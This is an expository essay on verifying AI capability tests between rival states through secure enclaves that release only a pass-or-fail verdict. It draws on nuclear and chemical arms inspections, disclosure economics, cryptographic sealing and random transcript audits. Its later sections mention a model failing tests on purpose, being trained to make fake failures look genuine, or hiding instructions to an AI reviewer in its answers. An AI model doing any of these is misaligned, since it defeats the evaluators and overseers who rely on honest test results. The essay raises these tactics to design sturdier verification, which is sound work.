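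An independent auditor could see more and vouch for the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Company boards and, in some cases, regulators would get full reports, and outsiders would get shorter or redacted versions. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Deception by a government with its own intelligence services would be even harder to rule out. Rival states would also have to find an auditor that both they and critics in each country trust.

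### The case for revealing little

A state that demands transcripts may get no evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues argue that external evaluation cannot work well unless it protects both sides' secrets, because developers are reluctant to give evaluators deep access and evaluators are reluctant to expose their tests. The need to keep tests secret has already limited one evaluation. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI puzzle test, because running the fully hidden part on the company's servers could have exposed it.

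A doubtful verdict can still be useful. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the test, and a safe model is 3.3 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. A pass then raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 77 percent, whereas a refusal to share transcripts leaves it at 50 percent or lowers it. Better elicitation, several markers and an AI scanner, all used inside the enclave, can make the verdict more credible. If these are not enough, the states could store the transcript under seal in case of a dispute.

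A government may treat a weak pass as a strong one. If it cancels work on protecting its power grid because the rival's model passed, a false pass could leave it worse off than if there had been no test. It can avoid this by estimating beforehand how likely an invalid run is and deciding which precautions it will keep even after a pass.

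## Yes-or-no results in nuclear and chemical inspections

Arms inspectors have worked for more than forty years on how to check an object without learning its secrets. A nuclear state may be willing to prove that a sealed container holds a warhead component, but accurate radiation measurements would reveal its design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurements inside a shielded enclosure, compares them with agreed limits and displays only whether the component meets each one. Information barriers are the closest precedent for a threshold verdict on an AI model.

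Inspectors first used such instruments at civilian plants. In 1980, six countries with gas centrifuge technology, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the European inspectorate Euratom began working out how to check uranium enrichment plants without exposing the centrifuges. *Information Barriers*, by Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, describes an instrument that came out of this effort, which measures the gas in a plant's pipes. Its final result is one of three: it has confirmed low-enriched uranium, it has not, or the pipe seems to be empty. That result can convey at most 1.58 bits. The instrument uses Wald's method of stopping once the evidence is strong enough, so an inspector could learn a little more by timing the reading.

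### The authentication problem

In *Information Barriers*, MacArthur sets two requirements. The barrier must prevent any release of classified information, whether accidental or deliberate. It must also give the inspector confidence that the equipment works and that the display depends on the hidden measurement, which specialists call the authentication problem. A box whose green light was always on would meet the first requirement, but the inspector would learn nothing from it.

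The host, meaning the state that owns the warhead, checks the first requirement in a process called certification. The inspector checks the second by authenticating the equipment. To help with both, engineers build the barrier from several simple layers, so that no single failure releases a secret, and leave out every function the measurement does not need. Both sides measure unclassified material in an "open" mode, with all the data visible, and the classified item in a "secure" mode, where they see only the lights. MacArthur adds in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that, although the data are secret, the equipment must be unclassified so that both sides can study its whole design.

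Close and colleagues prefer to measure as accurately as possible and restrict only what is displayed. Less precise measurement would also protect the secret, but they reject it because it makes false conclusions more likely. By the same reasoning, a long AI test with a yes-or-no result is better than a short test with a detailed score.

Authentication remains the harder requirement. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues still call it the crux of the problem, more than twenty years after the first prototypes for inspecting warheads. Their system uses machine learning to recognise weapons-grade material and is right over 90 percent of the time.

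### The Los Alamos demonstration

In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, using a real component of a US nuclear weapon. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, describes the equipment, which combined two gamma-ray detectors with a neutron counter big enough for a 30-gallon drum. In about an hour it checked six attributes:

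| Attribute | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks, at a significance of five standard deviations |
| Plutonium is weapons-grade | Less than 0.1 parts plutonium-240 to one part plutonium-239 |
| Mass | 500 grams |
| Age | Dividing line between old and new plutonium at 1 January 1997 |
| No oxide | Neutron parameter alpha of 0.5 or less, or no gamma-ray peak at 871 keV |
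| Symmetry | No detector bank more than 15 percent from the average |

The oxide rule distinguished plutonium metal from plutonium oxide. In oxide, radiation from the plutonium knocks extra neutrons out of the oxygen, which raises alpha. The system reported oxide only if alpha was above 0.5 and the 871-keV peak stood out by three standard deviations. An oxide sample that showed only one of these signs would have passed as metal.

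To test for symmetry, the system compared the neutron counts from eight banks of detectors. If the average was 1,000, a single bank at 1,200 was enough to fail the item. An AI evaluation could similarly fail a model for a high score in any one field, which would also reduce a detailed measurement to a one-bit result.

Six red or green lights can show 64 patterns, so the display could convey at most 6 bits, almost as much as an aggregate score on 100 questions. But the host could predict most of what the lights would show. A green light for mass, for example, disclosed nothing new about American designs, because it was already public that every plutonium core in a US weapon contains at least 500 grams.

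The order of the measurements was meant to build trust. The team first calibrated the detectors, then measured two unclassified samples in open mode: an uneven arrangement of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. It then switched to secure mode and measured the weapon component. Next, the Russians chose one of the two unclassified samples, the oxide, to be remeasured in secure mode. If the lights matched the earlier result, the machine was probably working the same way with its screens disconnected. Finally, the team showed that any attempt to open the enclosure cut the power, which erased the data, and the visitors examined the equipment.

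The system was certified for use at the American site, but the Russians did not authenticate it, although White writes that its builders documented it as if the Russians would. An earlier American prototype, shown to Russian and IAEA experts in 1999, was neither certified nor authenticated. The two countries designed another system together, and Russia built it. That system was certified at a Russian site, where its makers demonstrated it in 2009. It had features to help with authentication, but White does not report that anyone finished authenticating any of these systems.

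A later American design, finished in 2008, used commercial parts wherever possible. Its designers argued that both sides would trust mass-produced equipment more than custom equipment, especially if they picked the units at random. Commercial parts made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, because there was more software to check. It ran Windows XP from a 400-megabyte disc, while each computer in the 2000 system needed only about a floppy disk's worth of software.

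### What a yes-or-no display can still leak

Engineers designed these barriers by rules of thumb, without measuring how much the lights could reveal. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (2020), Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues proposed measuring this as the mutual information between the secret and the display, in the worst case for the host.

In an imaginary inspection used as a test case, a genuine item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. A detector counts gamma rays, and the display shows "valid" if the count falls in an agreed range. One choice of range could leak nearly 0.8 bits of information about the second isotope, out of a maximum of one. For example, an inspector who already knew that the item was either genuine with cobalt or fake with yttrium could infer the isotope from the verdict. A narrower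 range leaked very little about the isotope and still gave useful evidence of whether the item was genuine.

Reinhardt and colleagues conclude that displaying a fact reveals nothing about a secret only if the two are statistically independent. Choosing attributes carefully can bring a warhead inspection close to this, but not an AI test, because the skill being tested is itself one of the secrets.

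### Attributes and templates

An attribute check shows that an item has certain properties, which a fake might share. A symmetrical piece of weapons-grade plutonium heavier than 500 grams could turn several of the lights green even if it had never been part of a warhead. Template matching is stricter because it compares the item with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine.

Matching proves very little without a genuine reference object, and getting one is difficult. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, point out that a hundred identical items could all be identical to an empty container. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, suggest that inspectors make an unannounced visit to a missile base and pick a deployed weapon at random. This assumes that a state does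 not arm its missiles with fakes. Inspectors and hosts would then guard the weapon together until they had measured it.

### Comparing warheads without recording them

Template matching with ordinary detectors still puts secret data inside a machine. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method meant to avoid ever recording that data. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

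The method sends a beam of neutrons through an object into a row of detectors filled with droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Suppose a detector would show 1,200 bubbles with no object in the way and 700 behind a genuine warhead. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detector to enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles. A genuine warhead then adds 700, bringing the total to 1,200. If every detector shows about 1,200, the inspector sees the same result as with no object in the beam and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets through more neutrons might bring one detector to 1,350, which would expose it as a fake.

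The host could cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects, nine of them fakes, and the host has prepared nine sets of detectors to match the fakes. There is a 10 percent chance that the one genuine object gets the one genuine set, in which case nothing looks wrong. Otherwise there is a mismatch. If the measurement is good enough that the inspector misses a mismatch at most 10 percent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. A second independent round reduces it to under 4 percent.

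Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. An identical pattern gave a flat result, while three of four altered patterns stood out clearly. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, gave a result that chance would produce about 1.3 percent of the time.

The secret is safe only if the host is honest and the measurements are free of error. When an object does not match, the detectors partly reveal the pattern the host prepared. Philippe and colleagues regard this as a possible deterrent to cheating, but Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues note that an honest host faces the same risk if someone misaligns an object. An error too small to notice in one measurement could also gradually reveal the design over many. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues propose pooling the detectors before anyone reads them, so that nobody knows which bubbles came from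 which position. Shuffling the marks on an AI test works in the same way.

They also note that a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography convinces only the person who takes part in it, because others might suspect that the two sides invented the record. Two states with an arms agreement, however, usually want other countries to believe the result as well.

Engel and Danagoulian tested another way to hide the secret. The host places a filter of unknown composition in the beam, and the inspector compares the genuine object with the candidate behind the same filter. The experiment used molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium. A fake of a different shape matched the genuine object perfectly from one angle but did not match when turned by 45 or 90 degrees. The host has to change the filter for every new angle, because otherwise the inspector could compare the measurements and work out the shape.

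In the final report on a detector called COGNIZANT, Marleau (2025) objects that the host must also keep the prepared detectors and the filter secret, which makes authentication harder. Marleau's team put two objects on opposite sides of a detector and rotated a mask around it. One half of the mask is open wherever the other half is solid, so if the objects are identical, the detector's total count stays constant as the mask turns. The inspector may examine every part of the equipment. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials in which false objects set off alarms about as often as the team's models predicted.

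Even here, the proposed procedure ends with a yes-or-no result. The inspectors start the counter but see only whether the count has gone above an agreed maximum or below an agreed minimum. Marleau warns that the count can fluctuate slightly when an edge of the mask shades only part of the detector, and that these fluctuations could reveal design details to anyone who saved the data from many measurements. In August 2025, the team took its two prototypes to Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, and measured two assemblies built to resemble nuclear explosives. According to Marleau, the data correctly showed both a match and a mismatch.

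### No warhead treaty has used one

None of these systems has inspected a warhead under a treaty in force. Reinhardt and colleagues explain that inspectors under START and New START, the main treaties limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, but did not measure warheads. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes an information barrier that American scientists tested in 1999 for START III, a treaty the two countries never concluded.

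New START expired in February 2026. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that by late September no nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia remained in effect. The treaties limited missiles and bombers, so inspectors had little need to look inside a warhead, and the record does not show that information barriers failed. It also does not show whether a rival would accept a green light when its own security depended on the result. The IAEA did approve the enrichment monitor of the 1980s for real inspections, but that monitor protected centrifuge technology, not a weapon design.

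### Searching only for listed chemicals

Chemical weapons inspectors use a restricted result format in practice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a treaty whose lists, called schedules, cover chemical weapons and chemicals that could be used to make them. Its inspectors usually analyse a sample with an instrument that separates its components and records a pattern of masses for each. Software identifies a component by searching a library for a matching pattern.

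A full analysis of a sample from a chemical plant could expose a company's trade secrets. The OPCW Laboratory describes a "restricted" mode that some companies require for this reason. Analysts cannot use the large commercial libraries, only the OPCW's own database of about 5,000 scheduled chemicals, so the software can in effect name only substances on that list. American law sets a similar limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Samples* (2021), a plant must provide a sample, but inspectors may analyse it only to verify that it contains no undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless both sides agree otherwise.

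A report that names one of 5,000 chemicals, or none, can carry up to 12.3 bits, far more than the one bit of a yes-or-no verdict. An honest company can still accept such a report because it can name only chemicals on the treaty's published lists, not any others in the sample. This limit on what the report can reveal protects the company, and the number of bits does not measure it.

In the restricted mode, inspectors may be unable to identify everything in the sample, as the OPCW Laboratory acknowledges. They could fail to recognise a new poison that is not on the list. They could also miss a scheduled chemical whose pattern is not in the database, which the laboratory treats as a separate problem. The OPCW has also noted that its staff need data on relevant unscheduled chemicals. It gives no figure for how many violations the restricted mode might miss. When it investigates an alleged chemical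 attack, it does not limit the search to listed chemicals.

Restricted analysis can still produce false alarms because impurities can make a scheduled chemical seem present. Inspectors therefore divide each sample into eight portions and give one to the inspected state, which can use it to check a disputed finding. An AI tester cannot share its questions in the same way without spoiling them for later tests.

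The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) notes that no state has ever requested one. Experience with restricted mode therefore comes mainly from routine visits to declared sites, where inspectors have less reason to expect deception.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The plutonium in a warhead component gives off the same radiation no matter who measures it, and a host can hide this only by shielding or replacing the component. An AI model, by contrast, can give wrong answers on purpose, and its owner can retrain it between tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while no comparable method can show in advance that an AI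 system will do harm.

AI also has no equivalent of the six attributes. Physicists on both sides agree on what the ratio of two plutonium isotopes means, and would get the same number with different detectors. But a score of 14 on an AI test has no meaning apart from the 100 questions that produced it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would require models to score below a threshold on certain tests, but warns that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do.

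Warhead inspections also differ from the AI test in what the inspected state wants to prove. The host of a warhead inspection wants to show that something is present, so cheating requires a convincing fake. In the AI test, the state wants to show that a skill is absent, and it can cheat simply by failing on purpose. Chemical inspection is closer to the AI test because it is also meant to confirm an absence, but a chemical cannot deliberately avoid detection.

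AI tests pose a further problem because the tested state must not see the questions, which are part of the measuring instrument. At Los Alamos, both sides could know exactly what the machine measured and where each threshold was. In an AI test, the tested state could certify that the enclave releases only one bit, but it would not know what the test measures.

For this reason, some researchers think states should verify something else in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, cites 2023 work in which Baker argues that the difficulties may be manageable if states concentrate on things they can verify, such as the chips that train a model. The review compares this with controlling the supply of plutonium and enriched uranium. Counting chips would limit how powerful a model could become, but it would not show whether a particular model can attack a power grid.

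### What an AI test can borrow

Template matching is easier with models than with warheads because copies of a model are identical and their hashes can be compared without a neutron beam or any risk of physical misalignment. As with warheads, a match does not show that the reference was what its owner claimed. A hash comparison may also be stricter than a government wants, because even a harmless update changes the hash completely.

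The two operating modes would also suit AI evaluations well. Both states could first run a public model on public questions in the enclave with everything on view, then repeat the run with the outputs sealed. The testing state could also try the public model on its secret questions, first at home and then in the enclave. If the model gets 60 right at home, it should fail in the enclave. If it passed, the testing state would learn, before the rival's model took the test, that the tools or the marking program were broken. These trials would reveal little about the secret questions, since the tested state would learn at most one bit about them from each verdict.

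The simplicity of nuclear inspection equipment is harder to copy in AI evaluations, because an AI model needs far more hardware and code than a plutonium detector. Inspectors therefore could not authenticate the whole system as thoroughly. They could still require the short program that releases the verdict to run on very simple hardware, as in the American system with commercial parts, which did its final comparison on a single 8-bit microcontroller. The testing state would also need assurance about the machine that supplies the chip's input. *Information barriers and authentication* (2001) recommends working on authentication throughout development, because it is too late to add it to a finished system.

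A last-minute random choice could help the tested state check that secret questions are fair. Philippe and colleagues propose a procedure in which the inspector picks some of the host's detectors for the inspection and may take the rest home to check. For an AI test, the testing state could seal ten sets of 100 questions, and the tested state could commit to a model by giving its hash. The tested state would then choose one set at random for the test and open the other nine. If one of the ten sets were unfair, the tested state would find it 90 percent of the time, provided it could recognise an unfair question.

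The testing state would have to write 1,000 good questions to use 100, and its rival would learn from the nine opened sets what the testing state knows about cyberattack and what later tests are likely to look like. Opening one set instead of nine would reveal much less, but if one of the ten sets were unfair, this would catch it only 10 percent of the time.

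## Fixing the format in advance and releasing more in stages

Suppose the two states agree to exchange only a verdict, but the tested state also learns its model's total score and may publish it. That option can turn a one-bit format into a full score, even though nobody has to use it.

A model passes with any total from 0 to 19. If the testing state considers these totals equally likely, it expects about 9.5 right answers when it sees a bare pass, with no total. A state whose model got only 3 right wants the testing state to know that, so it publishes its total, as does every other state with 9 or fewer. A bare pass now means 10 to 19, or 14.5 on average, so states with 10 to 14 publish too. That leaves 15 to 19, with an average of 17, so states with 15 or 16 publish, followed by those with 17 and then 18. In the end only a state with 19 withholds its total, so the testing state can infer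 it.

Economists call this process unraveling. It also affects failing results, since a state with 20 right answers would like to show how narrowly its model failed. If states have the option to release totals, there are 103 possible outputs (101 totals and two bare verdicts), so the format can carry 6.69 bits instead of one. The same pressure can extend to domain scores. A state whose 14 right answers are spread evenly over the five fields has reason to publish its domain scores, and a state that doesn't publish them then looks as if it is hiding a cluster.

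### What unraveling assumes

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a seller of apples in closed boxes. The seller may be silent or vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal several pieces of data. The argument needs five premises, not all of which hold between rival states.

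| Premise | In a test between rival states |
|---|---|
| Anything a state shows is true | Holds if the enclave signs the score |
| Showing it costs nothing | Fails, because the score is also military intelligence |
| The rival knows that the state has a score to show | Holds only if the tested state receives the total |
| Both sides agree on which scores look good | Holds for compliance, but a low score also shows weakness |
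| The rival assumes the worst about anything withheld | Likely between rivals |

A state may keep even a good score secret if revealing it could do the state harm. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes an extreme case, Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies assumed the worst, as buyers do in Grossman's model, and wrongly concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing.

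In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2017) show that announcing good news can also make a sender look weak if the recipient has some private information of its own, as a state with spies would. This is because, among senders with good news, the weakest gain most from announcing it. Silence can therefore be stable if the standard is easy to meet, but full disclosure is the only stable outcome if the standard is fine enough or the recipient's expectations are low enough. An exact score is a fine standard, and rivals tend to expect the worst of each other, so two states should not count on modesty about good results to prevent unraveling.

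If the testing state promised to ignore volunteered scores, that would not help much either. Milgrom's model has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports, but Milgrom rejects it as unnatural, because a buyer who received precise information would use it.

The more reliable remedy is to withhold the score from the tested state as well. Both states approve the enclave's program before the test, and that program can calculate the verdict without giving either state the score. A bare pass then reveals nothing about the tested state's motives, because it had no score to disclose. Either state can still publish its own tests, but those would not carry the enclave's signature or use the secret questions.

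### Coarse grades and participation

A coarse format can also leave the recipient better informed if it leads more states to take the test. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) study a certifier that measures quality exactly and wants to inform the public as well as possible. Each firm knows its own quality and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to apply. Firms that do not apply look the same to the public as firms that fail.

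Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4. With exact scores, a firm of quality x gains x − 0.4 by applying. If every firm below x stays away, the public estimates their quality at x/2. The firm is indifferent when x − 0.4 = x/2, which gives x = 0.8, so only the best fifth apply. With a pass mark of 0.5, passing raises the public's estimate from 0.25 to 0.75. That gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost, so the better half apply. The public's mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between its estimate and the truth, is then half as large:

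| Scheme | Firms that apply | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | None | 0.083 |
| Exact score | Best 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail | Best 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, exact score from 0.8 | Best 60% | 0.011 |

Exact grades are better than pass/fail only when the cost of applying is below about 0.31. When high quality is more common than low quality, exact grades may attract no applicants at a cost where pass/fail still works. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also looked at environmental labels in rich countries. Only five of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or had more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades.

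A treaty could make testing compulsory, but no government has to sign it. The argument for a coarser format may be stronger for states than for firms, because much of the drawback of a test is what it reveals, and a coarser format reveals less. However, the firms that a coarse scheme brings in are of middling quality, and the worst still stay away because they expect to fail. A verdict-only agreement could similarly attract states whose models are fairly close to the limit, but a state that knows its model is dangerous has no reason to volunteer for a test in any format unless it expects to cheat.

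The last scheme in the table also suits firms better than states. It would publish exact totals for the safest models, such as those with fewer than 5 right answers. A firm with an excellent product wants everyone to know it, but a government may not want its rival to learn how little its model can do.

### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman explain more generally why a state might refuse inspections even when it intends to comply. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. The first state will keep the agreement if

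δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating in one period, λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of that effort. G is what the cheater would gain from success, compared with its position if the agreement collapsed. S is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater would lose if caught, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Success counts as detection because it reveals the new weapons.

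The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum. Above it, monitoring reveals so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of monitoring can support a deal.

Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed militarily inferior, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar military value, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships.

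The trade-off is severe for an AI test because the skill that the agreement limits is also one of the secrets. But detection doesn't have to be certain to meet the transparency requirement. In the previous example, where a run has a 20 percent chance of being invalid and an invalid run always yields a pass, the 100-question test still has a 72 percent chance of detecting a model with a true rate of 25 percent. That may be enough if the temptation to cheat is modest. Otherwise, the states need a way to raise the detection rate without exposing much more of the model.

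### Sealing the transcript

The states can release results in stages, exchanging a verdict at once and keeping the transcript sealed, then opening parts of it when agreed triggers occur. The seal is a cryptographic commitment. When the test ends, the enclave adds a long random number to the transcript, computes a hash of the two together and releases the hash. Anyone who later receives the transcript and the random number can recompute the hash and check that nobody has changed the transcript. Without the random number, someone could guess an entry that contained only "right" or "wrong" by hashing both versions and seeing which one matched.

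A single hash of the whole record would force the states to open everything or nothing. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) solves this with a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For 100 questions the tree has seven levels, so to open one transcript, the enclave releases it with its random number and seven hashes. The other 99 transcripts stay secret.

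Philippe and colleagues designed the scheme for North Korea, which would not want to hand the United States a list of targets at the start of negotiations. North Korea would instead commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites and reveal them one by one as talks progressed. The tree would have an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, including the empty ones, so that North Korea could later prove whether it had declared a particular place. Each entry would have layers, with the type of facility in the outer one and the number of warheads in an inner one. In an AI test, the outer layer could record whether the model refused, ran out of time or had a tool error, and the inner layer could hold the text.

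*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a similar system that tracks individual warheads. Each new entry in a warhead's record builds on the previous commitment, so a state cannot change earlier entries undetected, and the other side can demand that it open selected entries. The developers demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The system combines an American and a Russian family of hash functions, so the commitments remain secure if either family is secure. An agreement between the United States and China could pair an American function with SM3, China's national standard.

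The seal, a hash of 256 bits or more, can itself leak information. If hidden code can choose the random number, it can try about a million values until the first 20 bits of the hash encode part of a secret. To prevent this, both states should contribute to the random number. Each commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the enclave combines the two. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of joint coin flip for a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving an AI data centre. The design also splits the light in the outgoing optical fibre, so the data centre's owner can read everything the inspector receives and check that it contains only correct hashes.

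Someone also has to store the transcript, because the text cannot be recovered from a hash. The enclave could encrypt it, give each state a copy and split the key so that neither can open it alone. If the tested state could open the transcript whenever it liked, unraveling would start again, because a state that kept its transcript secret would look guilty. But a split key would let either state block an opening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That rule should cover refusing an agreed opening, but not refusing to reveal more than the agreement requires.

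Possible triggers include a random draw after every test, a limited number of challenges each year, and a count of tool errors above an agreed level. A trigger should not depend on the total score. For example, if the seal were opened whenever a model scored between 17 and 22, opening it would reveal that the score was close to the cutoff.

### Opening transcripts at random

Suppose that in 10 of the 100 runs, one for each question, the model failed because of a broken tool or a faulty answer key. A model able to solve 25 percent of the valid questions would then pass about 24 percent of the time instead of 10. If the states open k transcripts at random, the chance of finding at least one invalid run is

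1 − C(90, k) / C(100, k).

| Transcripts opened | 10 of 100 runs invalid | 50 of 100 runs invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 97% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The faults that distort a verdict most are therefore the easiest to find. For larger collections, Cankaya and colleagues calculate the chance of finding a false record with the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of false records and k is the number of records checked. For the column with 10 invalid runs, it gives 41 and 88 percent, which underestimates the chances because the formula allows the same transcript to be checked twice. By this formula, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

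These figures assume that the readers recognise every invalid run they see. If they miss a quarter of those runs, opening 20 transcripts exposes the problem about 81 percent of the time instead of 90.

Neither state should choose which transcripts to open. Milgrom shows that if a salesman can present only k pieces of evidence, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always sees the k most favourable ones. A tested state that chose five transcripts would likewise present five convincing failures. The testing state might instead choose the questions on power stations to see what its rival can do. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge the same conflict over nuclear sites, where random selection would give the United States more confidence but North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known. The states can use another joint coin flip to select the transcripts after the enclave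 has sealed the record.

After a pass, the draw can leave out the 14 successes, which contain working attacks, because the testing state is worried that some of the 86 failures were not genuine. Drawing only from the failures also makes the audit more likely to find those invalid runs. If all 10 invalid runs are among the 86 failures, opening five finds at least one 47 percent of the time, and opening 20 does so 94 percent of the time. After a fail, the tested state would instead worry that some successes were not genuine, and would want to check some of them.

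Leaving out successes also keeps the testing state from estimating the total number of right answers, which the verdict was meant to hide. If it opened 20 of all 100 transcripts and saw three right answers, it could estimate the total at about 15.

### What each opening costs

At 1,000 tokens per reply, each opened transcript can carry up to 17,000 bits. Five can carry 85,000 bits and 20 can carry 340,000, compared with one bit for the verdict. These amounts are still less than one part in two million of a model's weights, but they would exhaust any leakage budget sized for verdicts. The states would need a separate budget for audits, probably counted in transcripts.

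Opening a transcript can also expose the question. If only the testing state sees the transcript, its questions stay secret, but the tested state cannot check what it has given away or dispute its rival's reading. The tested state will probably insist on seeing the transcript too, and the testing state must then retire the question. Truong and colleagues point out that any question that reaches a developer's computers can end up in training data, whereas people who sit an exam remember only some of it. They report that the US standards agency NIST often keeps its face recognition test data secret even after an evaluation ends.

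If the states open five transcripts after each monthly test, they use up 60 questions a year, and a bank of 1,000 lasts nearly 17 years. At 20 a month, it lasts about four years. The bank runs out faster if the questions are related. Suppose the test's 100 questions consist of ten groups of ten, each built around one software flaw. Anyone who sees one question from a group can train a model to fail the other nine, so the states have to retire the whole group. Opening five transcripts at random exposes questions from 42 percent of the groups on average, and opening 20 exposes questions from 90 percent, so an audit of that size would use up nearly the whole test.

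The states could wait until a year after the test to open the transcripts. Disclosure would then do less harm, because the testing state would be about to replace the questions anyway and the tested state would have a newer model. But a method of attack shown in the transcripts may still work after a year, and a government that has to decide now whether to rely on a passing result cannot wait that long.

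### Review inside the enclave

Instead of opening transcripts, the states could have an AI reviewer they both accept check them inside the enclave. This would add only one possible result, "invalid", and raise the most a result could reveal from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. The reviewer could read all 100 transcripts instead of a sample, and the states would not need to retire any questions.

Reading every transcript makes up for many of the reviewer's individual mistakes. Suppose the reviewer flags 74 percent of invalid transcripts and 11 percent of valid ones, the rates found for GPT-5.4 on tool failures. In a test of 100 runs, it would raise about 11 flags if every run were valid and about 42 if 50 were invalid, so the enclave could easily tell the two apart. With 10 invalid runs, it would raise about 17. Voiding any test with 17 or more flags would catch such a test about 59 percent of the time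 and would void about 5 percent of valid tests. That is better than opening five transcripts but worse than opening 20.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. A reviewer that cannot recognise a certain kind of fault will miss it in all 50 cases. The tested state could also practise on a copy of the reviewer and train its model to write failures that look genuine, or to hide instructions to the reviewer in its answers. The two states could make this harder by approving several reviewers and choosing one at random after the test. They could also mix in transcripts with known faults and discard the review if the reviewer missed too many of them.

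Each state might prefer to send its own AI representative into the enclave and have the two argue over whether the test was valid. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, studied a related arrangement in which AI agents negotiate the sale of an invention in an enclave that deletes everything if they reach no deal. In theory, the seller's agent can then disclose everything. In 2,000 simulated runs with ten models, Bottazzi and Park scored how much it did disclose, from 0 to 1:

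| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation is valid | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

Seven models disclosed more when they saw a valid attestation, but three disclosed less. The agents were negotiating a sale, not reviewing transcripts, and the experiment used imitation attestations on ordinary computers. The result still suggests that an AI representative ordered to protect its government's secrets might hold back evidence even when sharing it is safe.

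Instead of an AI reviewer, cleared officials from both states could read the transcripts and jointly report "valid" or "invalid". They might notice faults that the AI would miss, but they would remember some of what they read, so the testing state would have to retire any question that the tested state's official had seen. The official count of 1.58 bits would not include anything they remembered.

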